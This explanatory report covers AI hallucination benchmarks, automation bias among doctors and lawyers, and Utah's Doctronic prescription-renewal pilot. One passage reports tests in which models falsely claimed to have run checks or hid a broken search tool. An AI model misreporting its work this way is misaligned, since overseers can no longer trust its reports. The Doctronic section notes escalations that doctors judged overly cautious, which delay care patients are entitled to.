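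Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 already have several successors, which should hallucinate less than the table suggests. The average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both without extra reasoning. The size of any further improvement depends on whether newer models have learned to read the sources they cite.

### Answering from memory

A more recent test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), measures models' recall in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The model gets no documents or search, so it must answer from memory or decline to answer. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

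On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The net score is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the share of all questions a model got wrong. Fable's net score is 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrongly. The remaining 10% were partial answers or refusals.

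Artificial Analysis (2026) gives fuller figures for Fable 5.1 on the previous version of the test. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% of all questions right. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, which is the share of wrong answers among the 32.8% of questions it did not answer correctly. Wrong answers therefore made up 0.726 × 32.8, or about 24%, of all questions and about 25% of those it attempted. A company promoting the model could accurately quote 24% from these results, while a critic could accurately quote 73%.

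The results also depend heavily on how often a model guesses. Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than its predecessor, Fable 5, but the share it answered wrongly rose by about the same amount. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. For every hundred questions, that is nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Most clinics would prefer Gemini's results, because a doctor can look up a missing answer but may not notice a wrong one.

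Argon's 4% came with a greater drawback, because it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. This follows from its small number of errors and its net score, which was outside the top three and so no higher than 46. The extreme case, in an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It presumably declined to answer nearly everything it did not know, which would have been most of the test.

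Progress has still been fast. According to Artificial Analysis, the best accuracy in April 2026 was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard was 17%. By September Fable 5.1 had reached 67.2% accuracy. The new version of the benchmark then removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores understate the improvement in accuracy. The company's overall model ranking now also includes the hallucination rate, with half as much weight as accuracy. That reduces the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised, at least for developers who care about this ranking.

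### Working from supplied documents

Professionals seldom want a model to answer from memory. A lawyer reviewing an acquisition has the contracts, and a doctor has the patient's record, so the more relevant measure is how often a model misstates documents it has been given.

The legal software company Harvey created a benchmark of legal tasks. In one public example, the model receives a folder of contracts and a memo, and must write a report on which contracts restrict a change of ownership. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Three language models judge each piece of work against a list of criteria and check it against the source documents. To receive credit, the work must meet every criterion and contain no material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader about something important.

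The standard is severe because, as LawSites explains Harvey's thinking, a memo that finds eight of ten serious risks is not 80% useful when one of the two it missed could cause the deal to fail.

In early December 2026, these were some of the results for models at their highest effort setting:

| Model | Tasks fully passed | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
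| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

A rate of 0.03 means about four material hallucinations across all 120 tasks, which is very low for long legal documents. Muse Spark 1.3 had about 200, even though it met a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top 15. A checklist of what the work should contain would have ranked it first, so a law firm that tests products only for completeness could easily choose the one that hallucinates most.

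Astra for Law had a material hallucination in at most 3% of tasks but failed to earn full credit on nearly 80%. Most of its failures must therefore have been missed criteria, such as an omitted risk or a wrong conclusion. A reviewer who checked only for hallucinations would approve most of the defective documents.

Assuming that errors are independent can also give misleading estimates. LawSites describes one task with 57 criteria. If every task were that long and Astra for Law had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would fully pass about 4% of tasks. It passed 20.8%, probably because its mistakes cluster in the harder tasks, although shorter lists of criteria would also raise the pass rate.

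Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) runs Harvey's private tasks without the hallucination penalty. Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1% of tasks passed and 96.3% of criteria met. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16.3% without the penalty and 15.0% with it, while Muse Wonder Full scored 23.3% and 13.1%. Such different gaps would be expected if the penalty lowers scores more for models that hallucinate more. But Vals AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores because the judges and software differ, and Fable 5.2 does not fit the pattern, since it scored lower without the penalty than with it.

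Some caution is warranted about the very low figures because one of the three judges in the version with the penalty is OpenAI's own GPT-6 Sol. Artificial Analysis averages the three verdicts and found little tendency for judges to favour their own company's models. However, the judges may still miss things that a partner in a law firm would notice.

Hallucination rates are also low in other tests that supply the model with data. On the Deep Data Research benchmark of 2026, they were mostly between 0% and 6%. But models can still make unsupported claims when they have the data, as happened in Joo and Kim's air-handling trial.

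Newer models seem less likely to report actions they never took. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, such as claiming to have run a check when they had not. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios cannot be used to calculate how often either model makes false reports in ordinary work.

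Medicine has less direct evidence. HALLUHARD's medical questions concern published guidelines, so its 29% figure does not apply to a note drafted from a recorded consultation. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, but the score depends on useful content as well as accuracy, so the missing 35 points are not a hallucination rate. MLCR-AA, a newer benchmark on long medical records, is closer to the clinic's task. Artificial Analysis fails an answer if it is incomplete or if any claim contradicts the record. That is a sensible standard, although the resulting score combines omissions and hallucinations.

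Finance has a similar gap. AA-AnalystAgent contains 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents of the kind a business analyst handles, and it scores only whether the final answer is correct. It therefore counts an invented revenue figure, which is a hallucination, the same as a mistake in adding up real figures, which ordinary software could prevent.

### Whether specialisation lowers the rate

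For adapted language models, the evidence that searching documents helps is much better than the evidence that further training does.

HALLUHARD provides the strongest evidence that search reduces hallucination, because it compares the same models with and without search. When Opus 4.5 could search the open web, its hallucination rate on medical guidelines fell by almost two thirds. Searching a curated library might reduce hallucination further, since the library contains fewer unreliable pages and its owner can make every document readable.

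*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the study cited in *Farris*, is less favourable to curated libraries. It found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in the legal research tools of 2024. Those rates are out of date, but they still refute the claim that retrieval by itself eliminates hallucinations.

The study can also be read as mild support for specialisation. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from it, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model from over a year later, hallucinated in about a third of its claims. The share of whole answers with at least one hallucination must be a good deal higher, and so probably higher than the 17% to 33% for the older legal tools. The comparison is too rough to justify choosing one product over another, because Fan and colleagues required citations, asked follow-up questions and used a different judge.

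A more recent comparison is between GPT-6.2 Astra and Astra for Law, which appears to be a legal version of it. Astra for Law fully passed the equivalent of 25 of the 120 tasks, compared with 18 for the general model. With so few tasks, that gap could be chance. The difference in material hallucinations, roughly four compared with seven, is even less conclusive, and the general model matched the legal one at its slightly lower effort settings. Astra for Law also seems to have its own legal search index, so any real advantage might come from search rather than training.

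Progress in general models raised scores on this benchmark about as much as specialisation did. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, passed 8.6% of tasks, and its general successor passed 15.0% in November. A firm that spent those two months adapting the older model might have done no better than one that waited for the new release.

Further training has had mixed results elsewhere. In PhantomBench, a benchmark from June 2026, medical training helped one model, while specialised variants of another did worse. A vendor's claim that its model was trained on a million medical papers is therefore not evidence that it hallucinates less. Training may teach the model facts, but it may also teach it to write like a specialist when it lacks the facts, which would make its errors harder to spot.

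### What a decisive test would need

Existing tests mostly compare different products on different questions. A decisive test would compare three versions of a single current model: as sold, with access to a curated library, and with further training on the field. Each version would work on the same documents, drawn at random from those a hospital, bank or law firm handles. Without random selection, the result would depend on how difficult the testers chose to make the questions.

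Qualified people would then check every claim against its source and record omissions separately. They would publish the counts per claim and per document, with serious errors marked, so that readers could calculate whichever rate they need. It would help to include documents that professionals had written without AI, and not to tell the checkers which ones those were. Readers could then compare the tool's error rate with that of professionals, since a rate of 3% might seem alarming but still be lower than a tired junior lawyer's.

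The testers would need far more than 120 documents. If 120 documents contain no serious hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean documents. Comparing versions takes even more, and the testers would need about 1,500 documents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that specialisation cuts the rate from 3% to 1.5%.

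The postgraduates who tested HALLUHARD's judge checked about 12 claims an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 3,750 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to check 1,500 documents with 30 claims each for a single version of the model, and the vendor would have replaced that version long before the results came out.

A cheaper design would have a language model check every claim and professionals recheck a random sample of its verdicts, including some on claims it accepted. The testers could then correct the overall hallucination rate for the checking model's mistakes. They could rerun most of the test on each new release within days, and the professionals would need to recheck only a few hundred claims each time. Hospitals and law firms already have the documents, so the main obstacles are confidentiality and the cost of the experts' time.

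## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Full review reduces errors only if the reviewer notices them, which Howe failed to do in *Farris*. Psychologists who studied automated machinery described similar lapses decades before language models existed.

### Attention, trust and fading skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial processes that a machine runs while a person only watches. It cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log was a classic way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A doctor who signs one correct draft after another may similarly stop noticing what the drafts say.

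Skills also fade without use. An operator who has only watched the automated system for years becomes inexperienced again, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A lawyer who has never researched a point without AI would be in the same position as those later generations.

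She also noticed a contradiction in the job. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the machine is doing it properly.

Later experiments supported much of this. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed them in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention. They also found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, which leads people to follow wrong advice or miss problems the machine hasn't flagged. Experts had both weaknesses. Practice alone did not fix the poor monitoring. Training, instructions and working in a team did not prevent automation bias.

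Those ideas come largely from control rooms and cockpits. Someone reviewing an AI draft usually has the source and can take time to compare the two, so reviewers might do better than operators. Recent experiments have tested this mostly on doctors.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.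 About 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each. However, the other group had correct advice on those cases, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice. The trial had no group of physicians working without AI, so it cannot separate the two effects.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 46 dermatology physicians first answer each question alone. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with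 help.

According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31. In the other 44 they had started with a wrong answer, and none of them found the right one, so physicians ended up right in about a third of the 92 cases. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of all the decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who reviewed its answers.

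These were exam questions, with no patient to examine. A doctor checking a clinical note against the patient's record has an easier task, because the record shows whether the kidney test took place.

Knowing the field helps reviewers catch errors, and seems to help more than a course about AI, but even experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only 19.8% when they were wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence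 Risk Estimates* found that medical training was much more protective in a simulation with 20 radiology residents and risk estimates from a language model, though the size of the effect is very uncertain with so few residents.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes at 16 primary care clinics in 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from these clinics. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. The clinicians therefore kept out the other 48, or 42%.

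### Reviewers who did better

In a randomised trial of a specialised model that reads lung tissue slides, pathologists did far better than the readers in the mammogram experiment. They did so even though the model's errors were rare, which should have made it harder to stay vigilant. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counts only 12 observations in which adopting a wrong prediction caused harm under its strict definition. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have got some of those slides wrong without help too.

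A likely reason is that the pathologists had to diagnose the slide anyway, so they had their own evidence in front of them. Someone who only approves a finished text can skip examining the evidence without anyone noticing.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another encouraging result, from a trial of a chatbot that helps with referrals to specialists. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot from those of physicians who had not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot, but the evidence is weaker than that because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed. The result also does not show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

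Reviewers can also reject good output. In a trial of AI alerts in primary care, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts rated about 92% of 1,000 alert-related outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of those encounters and ignored it in 232. The experts judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions clinically unjustified.

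Omissions are a separate difficulty. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on real requests for specialist advice and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians, in which those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better management plans than those with conventional resources, but often left out valuable suggestions from the model and scored below many AI systems working alone.

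### When the model is better than its reviewer

The results of a single trial depend heavily on the task and the tool, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation on average.

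They have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the results were similar:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row matters more in deciding whether to keep a reviewer, because review lowers quality if the AI does better alone than with a person. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than people alone when people were better at the task (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One research group showed this with two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying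 birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

This makes the loss of skill that Bainbridge described more serious. If a profession stops practising its skills, its work could go from resembling the bird task to resembling the hotel-review task, even if its tools stayed the same.

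The averages are not enough to settle the question for every profession, though. The 2026 analysis included the AI working alone in only 171 of its 1,955 results, and audited its agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Most of the 2024 results come from tasks in which people choose between answers. Checking whether a court ruling contains a quotation is different, because a lawyer can do it without being better than the model at legal research. The finding applies more naturally to diagnosis or share valuation.

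Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on accuracy. Only ten papers included feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31).

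None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the difference could have other causes. The objection is still a good one, but many workplaces resemble the experiments it criticises. A doctor who approves a false note may never hear about it, and a lawyer usually learns of a false citation from an opponent or a judge. Single-session studies also cannot show whether reviewers lose skill over several years, which may be the larger problem.

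### Two briefs that several people could have checked

Few experiments have tested whether lawyers catch errors planted in AI drafts, so some of the evidence comes from court cases. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, a firm of roughly 440 attorneys represented the housing authority. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a post-trial brief. The firm's policy required her to "meticulously review" the output, and she and several colleagues had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI output.

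She told the court that she knew other partners would review her work, and they did. The lead lawyer, who signed the filing, did not consider reading the cases part of his final review. After the other side reported that one important case seemed not to exist, the firm apologised and said an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the problem to her. The lead lawyer argued that only one of the 58 cited cases was false. His opponents then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims, as well as hallucinations in two earlier filings. In December 2025 the Illinois court fined the firm $50,000 and a lawyer $10,000, according to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*.

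The case is weak evidence about how well lawyers spot errors, because apparently nobody compared the brief with the rulings. It is better evidence about reviews by several people. The drafter expected the partners to check, and the lead lawyer assumed that someone already had. Each extra reviewer may have made the others less careful. The judge criticised the lawyers most harshly for misrepresenting the number of errors after the first warning.

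In *Dec v. Mullin*, the opposing lawyers, who are supposed to be the last check before the judge, also missed the errors. A lawyer's appeal brief cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. At the hearing, the lawyer denied using AI, then later wrote to the court that the cases came from another brief, which could not be located. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, admonished the lawyer in March 2026 but imposed no further sanction. It added that opposing counsel's failure to notice the errors "also gives us pause", Mondaq reports.

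The false citations were in the section on the standard of review, a routine passage about how closely an appeal court examines the decision under appeal. They supported a rule that nobody disputed, so the other side had little reason to look them up. In a New York bankruptcy case a few weeks later, opposing counsel caught invented citations in an emergency motion. Opponents presumably check most carefully where they hope to win something. A patient's invented kidney test is also in a part of the record that nobody disputes, so it may go unchecked too.

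### What checking costs

Reading every source adds to the time it takes to use the tool. The two postgraduates who tested HALLUHARD's automatic judge needed about five minutes per claim. Fan and colleagues report that the two gave the same verdict on the content of 92.5% of claims, so at least one of them was wrong on about one claim in 13.

A language model saves time when

time to write unaided − time to produce the AI draft > number of claims × time to check each one

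Suppose a lawyer could write a memo in six hours, including the research, or get a usable draft from a model in half an hour. The draft saves 330 minutes before checking. If each claim takes five minutes to check, checking 66 claims uses up the saving. The lawyer would still save three hours on a memo with 30 claims, but a memo with 100 would take nearly three hours longer than writing it without the model. Correcting the errors would take additional time.

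Checking a claim can take anywhere from seconds for a case name to perhaps an hour for a long judgment. In a clinic, finding a laboratory result might take 30 seconds, so a note with 20 such facts would take ten minutes to check. If the doctor could have typed the note in ten minutes, a tool that requires this much checking saves no time. It is then worth using only if it improves the note or if the doctor skips some of the checking.

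*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, published in Insurance Thought Leadership, says that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. Its author thinks retrieval and reasoning models are now changing this. He also co-wrote *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with the newer tools. The trial provides useful evidence about finished work, but without AI, students are slower than experienced lawyers, so a tool can more easily save them time.

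*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. Misdescribed rulings are therefore doubly hard to catch, because they take the longest to check and reviewers are most tempted to trust the draft. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that people without lawyers, and AI agents, can verify only the opinions they have access to, and asks courts to consider making all opinions free.

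### How many of the 50 errors remain

The earlier example had 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a detector that flagged 135, including 40 of the wrong ones. Assuming a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the outputs they check, checking everything would leave 15 errors, while checking only the flagged outputs would leave 22 (12 of the 40 flagged errors and the 10 that the detector missed).

But the smaller load might make the reviewer more careful. In 40 hours, a reviewer can spend 2.4 minutes on each output if they review everything, or almost 18 if they review only the flagged ones. Errors also make up 30% of the flagged outputs but only 5% of the full set, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. If the reviewer catches 90% of the flagged errors, four of them remain, the total falls to 14, and selective review leaves slightly fewer errors than full review.

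The comparison depends on how good full review was to begin with:

| Caught when checking all 1,000 | Errors left | Catch rate needed on the 135 flagged outputs to match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | Impossible |
| 70% | 15 | 87.5% |
| 50% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 34% | 33 | 42.5% |

The last row uses the share of CORA's wrong answers on which physicians ended up right. If reviewers are that weak, checking only the flagged outputs is better even when the smaller load improves their detection by just nine points. A good reviewer who catches 90% of errors does better checking the full set, because that leaves only five errors, while checking only the flagged outputs leaves at least the 10 the detector missed.

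A weaker detector that flagged 57% of errors, as the language-model judges did on RAGTruth, would leave 21 or 22 errors unread. Even if the reviewer caught every flagged error, selective review would then catch fewer errors than a full review that caught 70%.

No study described here measured how many errors the same reviewers catch when they check every output and when they check only the flagged ones. Checking fewer outputs could lower the catch rate, because flagged outputs may be harder to judge and the 95 false alarms among the 135 flags could teach reviewers to approve flagged outputs too readily. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning reviewers to check either the whole set or only the flagged part, with known errors added at a realistic rate. The rate matters because reviewers who see an error every few minutes may be more suspicious than those who see one a week, and the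 trial in Pakistan put errors in half the cases. Distinguishing a 70% catch rate from a 90% one would take about 62 known errors in each group, and more if reviewers differ a lot in skill. The trial should also count the correct outputs that reviewers make wrong.

### Ways to make checking work better

The most popular aid is a link from each claim to the passage that is supposed to support it. These links reduce the time needed to check each claim. In the CORA study they also gave physicians useful information, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support in at least one source and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

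The links were much less helpful when a wrong answer looked well sourced. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they found no support for CORA's wrong answer in the linked sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they did. Physicians who were already leaning towards the wrong answer may have read the sources more generously, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a law firm should not treat a linked passage as proof that somebody has checked the claim. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

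A warning about the particular case did better. Another randomised trial gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three language models from different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show which cues helped. The design is attractive because the doctor still sees every case and can catch an error that the rating misses, although a wrong green light might lead the doctor to accept the error.

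There is little evidence that reviewers are protected from a machine's errors by forming their own judgment before they see its answer, although many people recommend this. Every physician in the CORA study did so, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Readers also decided first in a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Correct feedback from the AI then raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so the losses might have been greater without the initial judgment.

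Judging first also means doing most of the work by hand, so the tool saves much less time. It may still be worth doing for a fraction of cases to preserve skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run an industrial plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and a law firm could have its junior lawyers research some briefs without AI.

Dividing the work is more promising. For example, software could check that cited cases exist, and the lawyer could check that they are described accurately. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that such comparisons do not establish what caused the difference. But the lawyer will see fewer errors, which makes it harder to stay alert.

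A possible remedy for that is to have the software occasionally insert a known error, tell the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it, and remove it before the output takes effect. None of the trials above tested this as a routine safeguard, but an experiment cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) supports it indirectly. Recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Planted errors would also provide the feedback that was missing from most of the experiments Berger and colleagues examined.

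Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake because the operator would stop trusting the computer. Her objection is weaker if reviewers know that some errors are planted and learn which ones soon afterwards. A clinic that planted 60 errors over a few months and found that its doctors caught 42 could estimate their catch rate at 70%, give or take about 12 points. It could then use its own figure to decide whether full review was worth the doctors' time.

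## What happened where human review was reduced

Organisations rarely publish what happened after they stopped checking every output. The best-documented attempt is in Utah, where an AI system called Doctronic renews prescriptions. The plan is to review only a sample of renewals after 1,250 patients. In October 2026, nine months after the launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot provides evidence on how often doctors agree with the system, but hardly any on what happens to patients when no doctor checks the renewal first.

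### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A Utah state office can suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI. For Doctronic, the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing laws. According to the launch announcement, Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a programme in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions.

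The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. Software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and compares them with the patient's history in Surescripts, a network that records prescriptions. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

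Otherwise the AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

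The system can renew 191 common drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. It also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

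That last exclusion is doubtful, because the list includes chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and certain blood thinners. In the same memorandum, the office proposes that patients on chlorthalidone have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill, and that patients on those blood thinners have current laboratory results before any release. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns. The state eventually dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

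Doctronic usually has no access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient received, but it does not reliably include laboratory results. If a patient wrongly tells the AI that a kidney test in March was normal, Doctronic may have no way to check. The state office considered requiring access to the record, but about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the rule would have excluded many of them. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason when they decline.

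The office defends this choice by arguing that many other renewals also happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's patients have. For many of these renewals, the automatic check therefore relies mainly on facts from the patient.

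### The results after five months

Utah published figures for the first five months in May 2026. They come to the following for every 100 requests, with the numbers rounded:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalated | Found it overly cautious | 9 |

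The AI recommended 72 renewals, and doctors agreed with 91% of them. The six requests in the second row matter most for autonomy, because without prior review they would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Not all were errors. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctors wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results.

A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal could have gone ahead. This gives a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two doctors accepted. Neither doctor accepted the other 3%, which is about two in every 100 requests overall.

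The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure from 91%, in this case to 97%. Suppose the second doctor had instead read all the recommended renewals and also questioned 9% of them. Both doctors would have questioned 3%, and each alone would have questioned another 6%, so both would have accepted only 85%. The reported figure for the same renewals could therefore have been 97% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needed approval from one doctor or both.

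Agreement also does not prove that a renewal was correct. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a side effect that its questions didn't cover. They also worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in showing that its system is safe, and reviewers tend to accept a machine's output even without such an interest. Fierce Healthcare, which describes the sample as small, reports that the state has begun an independent review. If the sample consisted of 250 requests, the margin of error on the 91% would be about four percentage points.

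Before the launch, Doctronic had cited a 99.2% match between its treatment plans and those of doctors in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The study, whose authors included the company's two founders, also found no clinical hallucinations. It covered a different task, so it does not contradict the 91%, but it was a poor guide to how often doctors would accept the system's renewals.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had graded the risk from its disagreements with doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. This is reassuring about the service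 as it runs now, but a doctor was approving every prescription, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence about what would happen without that approval.

The state and the company differ over the nine overly cautious escalations. The state office wrote in its data sheet that "for a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, the doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. To do so safely, the company would have to distinguish those nine cases from the 19 in which the doctors agreed with the escalation.

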